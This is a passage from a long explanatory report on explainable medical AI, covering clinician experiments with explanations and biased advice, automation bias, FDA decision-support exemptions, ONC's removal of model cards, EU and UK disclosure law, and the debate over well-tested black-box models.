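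Much of the research measures trust because it is easy to ask about. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. That finding matters to companies selling these systems, but hospitals cannot use it to judge whether the extra trust is deserved.

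### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In three of the six AI-assisted cases, each clinician saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

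Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not significant, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heat maps. The heat maps may therefore have prevented more than half of the loss, or none of it. Even with heat maps, clinicians who saw biased predictions were less accurate than they were without AI.

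This was a favourable test for heat maps because the clue lay outside the lungs, like the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays. But DeGrave and colleagues were looking for faults in a model, while the clinicians in this experiment were trying to diagnose a patient. To use the heat map, they had to realise that a highlighted bone meant the model had estimated the patient's age, and that this made its prediction unreliable.

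*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) also found that wrong advice made decisions worse. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without AI and 0.299 with a wrong recommendation, a statistically significant drop. The rise to 0.384 with a right recommendation was not statistically significant.

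Some recommendations came with a list of four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the prediction. The average score was 0.262 when wrong advice came with this list and 0.298 when it came with no explanation. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so the list may have made wrong advice more harmful, but the experiment does not establish this. The paper emphasises that 0.262 is significantly below the score without AI, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the list from the effect of the wrong advice.

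The dermatologists agreed with 63.0% of the system's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them, an increase that could be due to chance. Together, these experiments provide fairly good evidence that explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that explanations make wrong advice more dangerous.

### Automation bias

Automation bias includes following a system's wrong suggestions and missing problems it did not flag. Checking takes effort, and people have little reason to check a system that is usually right.

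Both errors occurred in a chest X-ray experiment that *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites for its findings on types of explanation. In the experiment, 220 physicians, most of them still in training, read eight X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Of the 56 physicians told by the supposed AI that a normal X-ray showed pneumonia, only 17 called it normal, compared with 151 of the 164 who received the right advice. Another X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Of the 48 physicians told this image was normal, 10 found the hernia, compared with 149 of the 170 who were told about it. Nobody read the images without advice, so the experiment does not show how many physicians would have made these mistakes alone.

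The experiment compared local explanations, which drew boxes around the abnormality, with global explanations, which showed a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, which is not a clear difference. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right. The boxes may therefore have helped partly by making physicians less inclined to check. Physicians did not rate either type as clearly more useful, so asking them would not have revealed the effect.

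Clinicians' stated views of AI can also differ from how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes earlier research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it.

Even an explanation without useful content might encourage reliance. Lack and colleagues cite research in which random explanations increased trust. Jacobs and colleagues tested a placebo explanation, which said that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, and found no clear effect on accuracy. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a stronger test. Doctors chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled so that it gave the wrong importance to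 each piece of patient data. If scrambled explanations help doctors as much as real ones, the benefit does not come from their content.

A doctor who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the doctor is right 70% of the time. If the doctor can't tell which cases the system gets wrong, the best strategy is to always follow it, which means making all of its mistakes.

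Clinicians also err by relying too little on a system. The simulated system in the antidepressant experiment would have scored 0.667 by itself, but clinicians who saw its recommendations scored 0.356, the same as without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a trial of GPT-4, where access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning even though the model did well alone. In two later trials, doctors performed better with a language model than without one, but not clearly better than the model alone. In these situations, an explanation that merely encourages doctors to agree with the system could help, provided the system is better than the doctor.

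### Which clinicians benefit?

Studies disagree about whether explanations help experienced clinicians more than inexperienced ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Chanda and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about examining moles through a magnifying lens gained more from the explanations, while accuracy fell most among those who rarely did such examinations.

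The kind of explanation may account for some of this, though nobody has tested that directly. A box on an X-ray can direct a beginner to something they would have overlooked, but a statement that a mole has "polymorphous vessels" helps only a reader who can recognise them. In the chest X-ray experiment, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes than with examples only when the system reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only when it reported low confidence.

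Experienced clinicians may also check the information a system shows them more than junior clinicians do. Zhu and colleagues recorded the screens of nine senior and three junior clinicians. The senior clinicians inspected points on the patient's risk curve more than three times as often as the juniors, and moved between past and current data about four times as often. With the system, the seniors took slightly longer than without it and the juniors took about a third less time, but neither change was statistically significant.

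Accuracy was available for only eight kidney clinicians, who each judged five cases with the system and five without. They got 29 of 40 right with it and 25 of 40 without it. The three juniors among them got 9 of 15 right with it and 11 of 15 without it. The full group of 16 reported less mental effort and more confidence when using the system. The lower effort benefits busy staff, but the extra confidence is worrying if accuracy has not improved.

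In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning were more confident but less accurate. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Training clinicians to distrust algorithms could therefore do harm if it leads them to reject good advice along with bad.

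### Explanations a clinician can check

An explanation is more likely to expose a mistake if the clinician can compare it with the patient. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* tested several displays for a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One marked individual lesions, so radiologists could check on the scan whether each one was really there. This helped them find local errors, but it did not show how the system had got from the lesions to a stage. The most trusted display followed clinical reasoning more closely and took more effort to read. An abstract display often reduced trust.

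Jacobs and colleagues also tested rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A psychiatrist can check this explanation because they know whether the patient sleeps badly and whether the drug is sedating. Wrong advice did somewhat less damage with these rules (0.327) than with the list of items from the patient's history (0.262), but again the intervals overlap.

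The format of a written explanation can also affect clinicians' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists were most accurate when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format that doctors use every day, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step text may give a radiologist more individual statements to compare with the scan.

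Some explanations cover something other than what the clinician wants to know. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The system sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements, then recommends whichever of 25 treatments has the best estimated outcome for that group. A SHAP chart showed the five measurements that most influenced a patient's group assignment. Because the chart explained only the grouping, a doctor couldn't use it to find out why the system recommended a blood-pressure drug rather than more fluid.

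Time pressure could make even a good explanation useless, but these experiments provide little evidence about its effect. Physicians in the chest X-ray study spent about 19 seconds considering boxes and about 23 considering examples, but they were working online without an emergency. Intensive care staff in Toronto disliked examples when time was short.

### Decisions with no known right answer

Researchers can check a melanoma diagnosis against a tissue sample, but they usually cannot know how a sepsis patient would have fared with a different treatment. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* therefore measured whether 24 intensive care clinicians agreed with the AI, with the doctors who had treated the real patients, and with colleagues who had not seen the AI's advice. The researchers picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from common practice.

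Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but the clinicians often followed only part of its advice. The paper calls this negotiation. For instance, a doctor might start the recommended drug but wait before giving fluids. Experiments that record only acceptance or rejection miss such choices. This study also does not show whether the partial choices were better or worse than the AI's recommendations.

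Physicians' own judgement is not necessarily a safe alternative to AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who treated difficult written cases without AI chose an optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions. The experiment randomly assigned 228 physicians to three forms of advice from a system that was good overall but weaker on complex cases. The researchers hoped these forms would limit reliance on bad advice by leaving physicians more room for their own assessment.

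### How far the results apply to patients

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. Participants could not examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test, any of which might help them catch a wrong prediction. They also faced no consequences for a mistake and had no other patients to look after, so they may have been more or less attentive than usual.

Researchers, not AI systems, wrote the advice in the antidepressant and chest X-ray experiments, and radiologists drew the boxes on the X-rays by hand. Grad-CAM maps are often less precise than hand-drawn boxes, so real explanations may help less than these did. Advice was wrong in a quarter of the X-ray cases and a third of the antidepressant cases that included a recommendation, and half of the AI-assisted respiratory cases used a biased model. Clinicians might become less watchful with a product that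 is rarely wrong. They might also learn its weaknesses over months of use, which Jacobs and colleagues prevented by attributing each recommendation to a different model.

Study quality is another problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it described as most rigorous compared three types of explanation, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

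The experiments are also too small to detect modest benefits. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 72.3% to 73.2%, as in the melanoma study. If different clinicians judged the cases with and without explanations, researchers would need nearly 40,000 diagnoses in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Having the same clinicians judge the same cases both ways would reduce that number. A trial of whether patients live longer would need to be even larger, because most changes in diagnosis do not affect whether a patient survives. None of the experiments with clinicians described above followed patients to see whether explanations improved their health.

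## What does the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

The experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect that an explanation will help a doctor catch a wrong recommendation. American law nevertheless relies on doctors to catch such errors for a large class of software. If a professional can check the basis for a program's recommendations, the program may fall outside FDA regulation. European law requires different information to be disclosed to authorities, hospitals and patients, and patients usually get the least.

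### When decision-support software is not a device

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
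2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

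FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency applies these criteria. It is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

Software that analyses medical images is always a device because it fails the first criterion. The FDA counts X-rays, tissue slides and skin photographs as medical images, as well as pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. A program that only measures a nodule is a device, and so is a deep network that diagnoses it, so a developer does not gain an exemption by replacing an opaque image network with an interpretable one.

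The same criterion separates single measurements from series. One blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. It treats repeated measurements over 24 hours of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, as a pattern. Yet one of its examples of exempt software interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes creatinine. An acute kidney injury alert that compares creatinine results over 48 hours could plausibly be either a device or exempt.

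The third criterion covers only advice to professionals, so software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. It also excludes software that gives a directive instead of options. The FDA's 2022 guidance had taken a strict view of this and treated many risk scores as devices. The agency now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, it will not enforce the device rules. Its examples show where this leniency ends:

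| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
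| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation from near-real-time measurements |

A calculator like QRISK2 would probably belong in the left-hand column in the United States, provided doctors could review the basis for its scores.

### What the professional must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide the following in the software or its labelling:

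- the intended use, the intended user and the intended patients;
- the input data, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they need to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- information about the individual patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

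The description of the data should be detailed enough for doctors to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The study results should show any groups for which the algorithm performs inconsistently or has not been tested. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests showing the information most important to the decision first, with more detail available on request. Developers can use other methods if these allow independent review, and some may need to test whether users understand what they are shown.

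Much of this list matches what clinicians in Toronto and the Netherlands asked for, but it does not include an uncertainty range for the individual patient's estimate.

The FDA's guidance does not require a model that people can interpret. It accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a description of the general approach, and it applies the same recommendations to complex and proprietary software. A neural network that works on ordinary patient data could therefore qualify in principle. The agency says that doctors benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the patient, and it faults one hypothetical program for not identifying the variables that most influenced its recommendations. A developer could use a SHAP chart to show those variables. But the guidance sets no test of whether such a chart is faithful to the model, so a doctor could review an explanation that doesn't match how the model reached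 its recommendation.

### Why urgent software fails

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, no matter how much its maker discloses. A professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and the agency believes that urgency increases automation bias. One of its examples is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm, a description that fits Epic's sepsis model.

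Other examples involve no image or continuous signal and fail largely because of timing. One program estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from symptoms, a previous diagnosis and a blood level, and recommends an antidote for high-risk patients. Another uses a radiologist's reported findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger centre. A doctor who had a few minutes could follow either calculation on paper.

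It is sensible to regulate time-critical software as a device. The less time a doctor has to question an alarm, the more its safety depends on prior testing, which the FDA can require only if the software is a device. But the line between urgent and non-urgent use is hard to draw. The guidance classifies software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need hospital admission as time-critical, although the doctor may have days to respond.

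### Review by the doctor in place of review by the agency

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can affect whether a program is a device, even when two programs could use identical methods. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with a similar diagnosis and background. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and the studies that best match the patient. It is not a device. The other program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it withholds the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies.

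A third example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram based on the medical record and the radiologist's report. It is a device because the company does not adequately disclose the inputs, the separation of development and validation data, or the variables that led to a recommendation. If the company disclosed all this, it could presumably sell the same program without FDA review. It would not have to ask the agency first, because developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies and risk enforcement if they are wrong.

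The exemption has a practical justification. Most of the FDA's examples of exempt software are modest tools, such as screening reminders, drug interaction warnings and lists of treatments from a guideline. Hospitals write and change thousands of these, and no agency could examine each one. A doctor who sees a reminder next to the guideline it came from is well placed to notice when it does not suit the patient.

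But a doctor reviewing one recommendation cannot measure how often the software is wrong. The doctor also cannot review an alert that never appears, like the missing beta-blocker reminders, or see a bias that shows only across thousands of patients, like the one in the care-management algorithm. Disclosing study results helps with such faults only if somebody has done the studies, and the FDA does not check in advance that studies exist for exempt software.

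### What the FDA sees and what the public sees

A company whose software counts as a medical device usually has to send the FDA evidence before selling it. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The submission normally includes the software's requirements, a risk analysis, verification and validation results, and the proposed labelling. FDA reviewers can ask for more data, but they mostly judge documents and test results and do not usually run the model themselves.

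The public sees much less. For a 510(k) device, the FDA typically publishes its decision letter and the company's summary, while trade secrets stay confidential. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as details of the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Summaries published after the FDA and its partners issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher. Nearly half of the devices reported no clinical study, and more than half reported no measure of performance.

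A device with a poor summary may still have been well tested, since the agency may have seen results that the company left out. Hospitals also receive labelling, which can contain more than the summary. But outside researchers often cannot use the public record to compare two products or find out whether either was tested on children.

### The rise and fall of the model card

For a short time, there was another source of information about software inside hospital record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so few developers go without it.

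ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the certification requirements for decision support. From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how its developers validated it and would monitor it. ONC called these model card requirements, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes. Developers also had to assess and manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

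The rule required developers to disclose information about their tools but did not require the tools to perform well. A developer with no external validation could comply by stating that the information was not available. Even that statement would have been useful to a hospital considering the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The rule covered only predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified record software, so a hospital that bought a separate AI product could not rely on getting the same disclosures.

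In December 2025 ONC proposed removing the 31 attributes and the risk management requirement. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), on 28 October 2026 as Federal Register document 2026-21943. In it, ONC presents the changes as a way to reduce burdens on developers and encourage innovation. After public comment, ONC gave up many of its other proposals and removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But according to the National Law Review, it kept only a reduced decision support criterion, without the source attributes or the risk management duties. Those duties end on 28 December 2026, less than two years after the model cards were introduced.

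### Who read the model cards?

ONC's main argument was that the cards had not worked. Its proposal (ASTP/ONC, 2025) cited developers' reports that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use them. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the cards had led any hospital to remove an untested algorithm. In 2024 it had estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose more sensitive sepsis models, but it now found no sign of those benefits.

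Two further reasons had little to do with whether anyone read the cards. An executive order of January 2025 called for the removal of rules that hindered American leadership in AI. Makers of certified record systems also complained that they had to disclose information while other technology companies selling similar tools did not. ONC accepted that it lacked the authority to apply one rule to all of them. The complaint is fair, but extending the requirement to the other companies would have resolved it just as well as abolishing the requirement.

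There was little evidence about how the cards were used. When ONC published its proposal, they had been available for less than a year, and its account of how clinicians behaved came from the trade association of the companies that had to produce the cards. Hospitals did not have to publish who had opened a card. That account is still plausible, given how little the Dutch interviewees liked the model card.

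Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, and that some said the cards were mainly for hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams rather than bedside clinicians. These teams could ask for the card before a tool went live, then compare the developer's claims with the tool's later performance. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, California's attorney general argued that providers need the cards to comply with anti-discrimination laws, since a hospital can be liable for a biased tool built by someone else.

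This is a good reply to the claim that the cards had no useful readers, but its supporters also had no figures on how often governance teams used the cards. A card that one committee reads carefully before a purchase could affect every patient in the hospital, and counting the clinicians who opened it would not measure that effect.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the capabilities ONC removed from certification will depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group can probably insist on disclosure, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who know what to ask. Hospitals and clinicians commented that this work would shift to them, and ONC may return to AI oversight in its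 next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

HTI-5 does not change the FDA's fourth criterion. A developer who wants the exemption for decision-support software still has reason to disclose the intended patients, the data and the validation results, which were also on the model card. But the two agencies' policies now rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile. ONC dropped the cards partly because clinicians lack the time or training to use this kind of information, whereas the FDA exempts software from review on the assumption that, outside emergencies, they have both. Both agencies could be right if clinicians read a few important facts beside a recommendation but ignore a card several clicks away. If clinicians ignore both, nobody outside the company may be checking the exempt software.

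### Europe's separate audiences

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk and places its strictest general requirements on those it classes as high-risk. Most medical AI is in this class because it is a medical device that needs an independent check before sale. The EU's medical device rules require this check for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act also lists specific uses that make a system high-risk, including emergency patient triage, ambulance dispatch, and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services.

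The maker of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation under Article 11, including descriptions of the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and tests. The public has no general right to see it. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can see the documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing. They can also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and if other tests and audits have proved insufficient. The independent bodies that check products before sale can get access to the trained model as a last resort. The law therefore allows European inspectors almost every kind of access an engineer could want, from documents to model weights.

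Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for a deployer, the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions for use must state the intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks and required input data. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of patients. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable".

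The wording of Article 13 concerns a system's output, not the calculation that produces it. The text therefore supports a weaker reading than a ban on black boxes, and under that reading good documentation can be enough for many systems. Some lawyers and researchers would like the article to require more.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system if necessary. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties concern design and staffing, so a company can comply with them without showing that doctors reject wrong advice more often.

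None of these requirements applies to high-risk medical systems yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III uses. The date for medical devices is August 2028.

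| | Medical devices | Uses listed in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A network that looks for cancer in mammograms | A system that sets priorities in an emergency department |
| Original date | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Date after the 2026 amendment | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Patient's right to an explanation under Article 86 | No, unless Annex III also lists the use | Yes, for decisions with a significant adverse effect |

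Systems on sale before these dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their makers later change the design significantly. The rules for devices could also change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where most of these requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Meanwhile, makers still have to satisfy the EU's medical device rules. These require evidence of safety and performance, but they require a public summary of that evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

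### What a patient can ask

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

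The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III. Suppose the woman who became short of breath after her flight goes to an emergency department, where an AI triage system puts her low in the queue. Article 86 would entitle her to ask the hospital what role the system played. If a second system then reads the scan of her lungs and misses the clot, she would have no such right, even though this mistake is more serious. The second system is high-risk as a medical device, but Annex III does not list scan reading.

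The difference arises because systems can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III mainly covers decisions about access to things such as jobs, benefits and emergency care, where someone may want to challenge a refusal. Medical devices are classed as high-risk through product safety law, which traditionally protects patients by controlling what companies may sell. This explains the difference but does little to justify it from the patient's point of view. A device can still be covered if its use is also listed in Annex III, as with a triage system that counts as a medical device.

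The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also requires disclosure. It already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not be relied on to pay.

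The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Sending a patient the MELD formula would not meet that standard, however accurately the formula describes the calculation. A better answer would be that creatinine contributed the most points to the score of 22, and that the score would have been 15 if creatinine had been 1 instead of 2. The second statement is a counterfactual explanation, which the patient could still mistake for treatment advice.

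A company cannot refuse a request for an explanation just by calling the algorithm a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the patient's. The authority or court may therefore see details that the patient does not.

The GDPR right will not help most patients, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But it may still apply if the doctor relies heavily on a score. In *SCHUFA*, a credit-scoring case decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same argument might apply to a hospital where staff almost always follow a triage score, but it would be harder to make about an algorithm's analysis of a scan that a radiologist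 also reads.

American patients have no comparable general right under federal law, and state laws tend to require notice instead of explanation. California, for example, requires clinics and hospitals to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The label does not have to explain the reasons for the advice in the message.

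### The United Kingdom

In Britain, which has not copied the AI Act, the MHRA regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. In 2024 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. These recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limits, but they are not binding. In England, NHS safety standards require suppliers of health software and the organisations that install it to document its hazards and how they control them. This gives a hospital's safety team a formal reason to ask the supplier for information that American hospitals must now get mostly through contracts.

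Patients' rights come mainly from the UK's version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means, but kept stricter limits on those based on health data. People affected by such decisions can ask for information about them, contest them and have a human intervene. The Court of Justice's ruling in the Austrian case does not bind British courts, but they may consider it.

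## Is a well-tested black box good enough for medicine?

American and European law can allow black boxes in medicine if their makers can show that they work. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (*BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*), Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether hospitals should use black boxes and found no consensus and no trend towards either side. The two camps they describe are reliabilists, who think good test results are reason enough to use an algorithm, and principlists, who want to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

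### The argument from aspirin and lithium

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London built the best-known defence of black boxes on cases like these. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, so a careful test of whether something works is often more reliable than a theory of why it should.
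2. Doctors are therefore right to use treatments that pass such tests, even if nobody can explain them.
3. A black box that has passed careful tests for a particular task is in the same position as those treatments.
4. Choosing a less accurate model over a more accurate one puts patients at risk.
5. Hospitals should therefore not prefer simpler models as a rule, unless they have good evidence that the benefits to patients outweigh the lost accuracy.

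London supports the first premise with the history of breast surgery. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's description of a blanket preference for simpler models as "a lethal prejudice".

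London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The low rating is correct if the aim is to predict who will die under usual care. The mistake would be to use the model to decide who gets that care, because nobody had validated it for that task. London is right, but someone has to notice that the two tasks differ, and the researchers noticed because they could read a rule about asthma.

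### Trusting a reliable process

People can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics because it is usually right. This illustrates reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version of it to medicine. In their example, doctors are justified in believing that a black box's chemotherapy dose is right if the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, the system's history of successes and failures, expert judgement, and robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on a poor simplification in the model.

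Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain the black box doesn't solve the problem, because doctors then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This argument is strong against heat maps and other post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a formula like MELD, which needs no second program to explain it.

The formal version of their claim is fairly weak, holding only that a reliable process is more likely to produce trustworthy results next time than an unreliable process that happened to be lucky. It sets no threshold for how reliable a dosing program has to be before a doctor should use it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) also points out an apparent contradiction, since Durán and Jongsma say in one place that reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency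 is necessary for establishing reliability. *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma's reply to their critics, discusses reliabilism as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

They never claimed that a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis. Two doctors both believe the warning and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Each still has to weigh the risk of sepsis against the risk of treatment.

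Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of post hoc explanations. They argue that these explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. Changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and an inaccurate explanation can mislead investigators after an accident. If regulators required explanations, developers might also have to give up complex models that are hard to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in tasks such as reading images or genetic data. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to demand clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. They exempt inherently interpretable models from their criticism and would require them for rationing scarce treatment such as dialysis, even if this meant some loss of accuracy.

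### Is a black box like a drug?

Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. Babic and colleagues observe that these doctors trust the drug because the FDA approved it and other experts scrutinise and use it. A black box could earn trust in the same way. The comparison is a good argument against the view that doctors must understand everything they use, but drugs and algorithms differ in several ways that affect how much a test proves.

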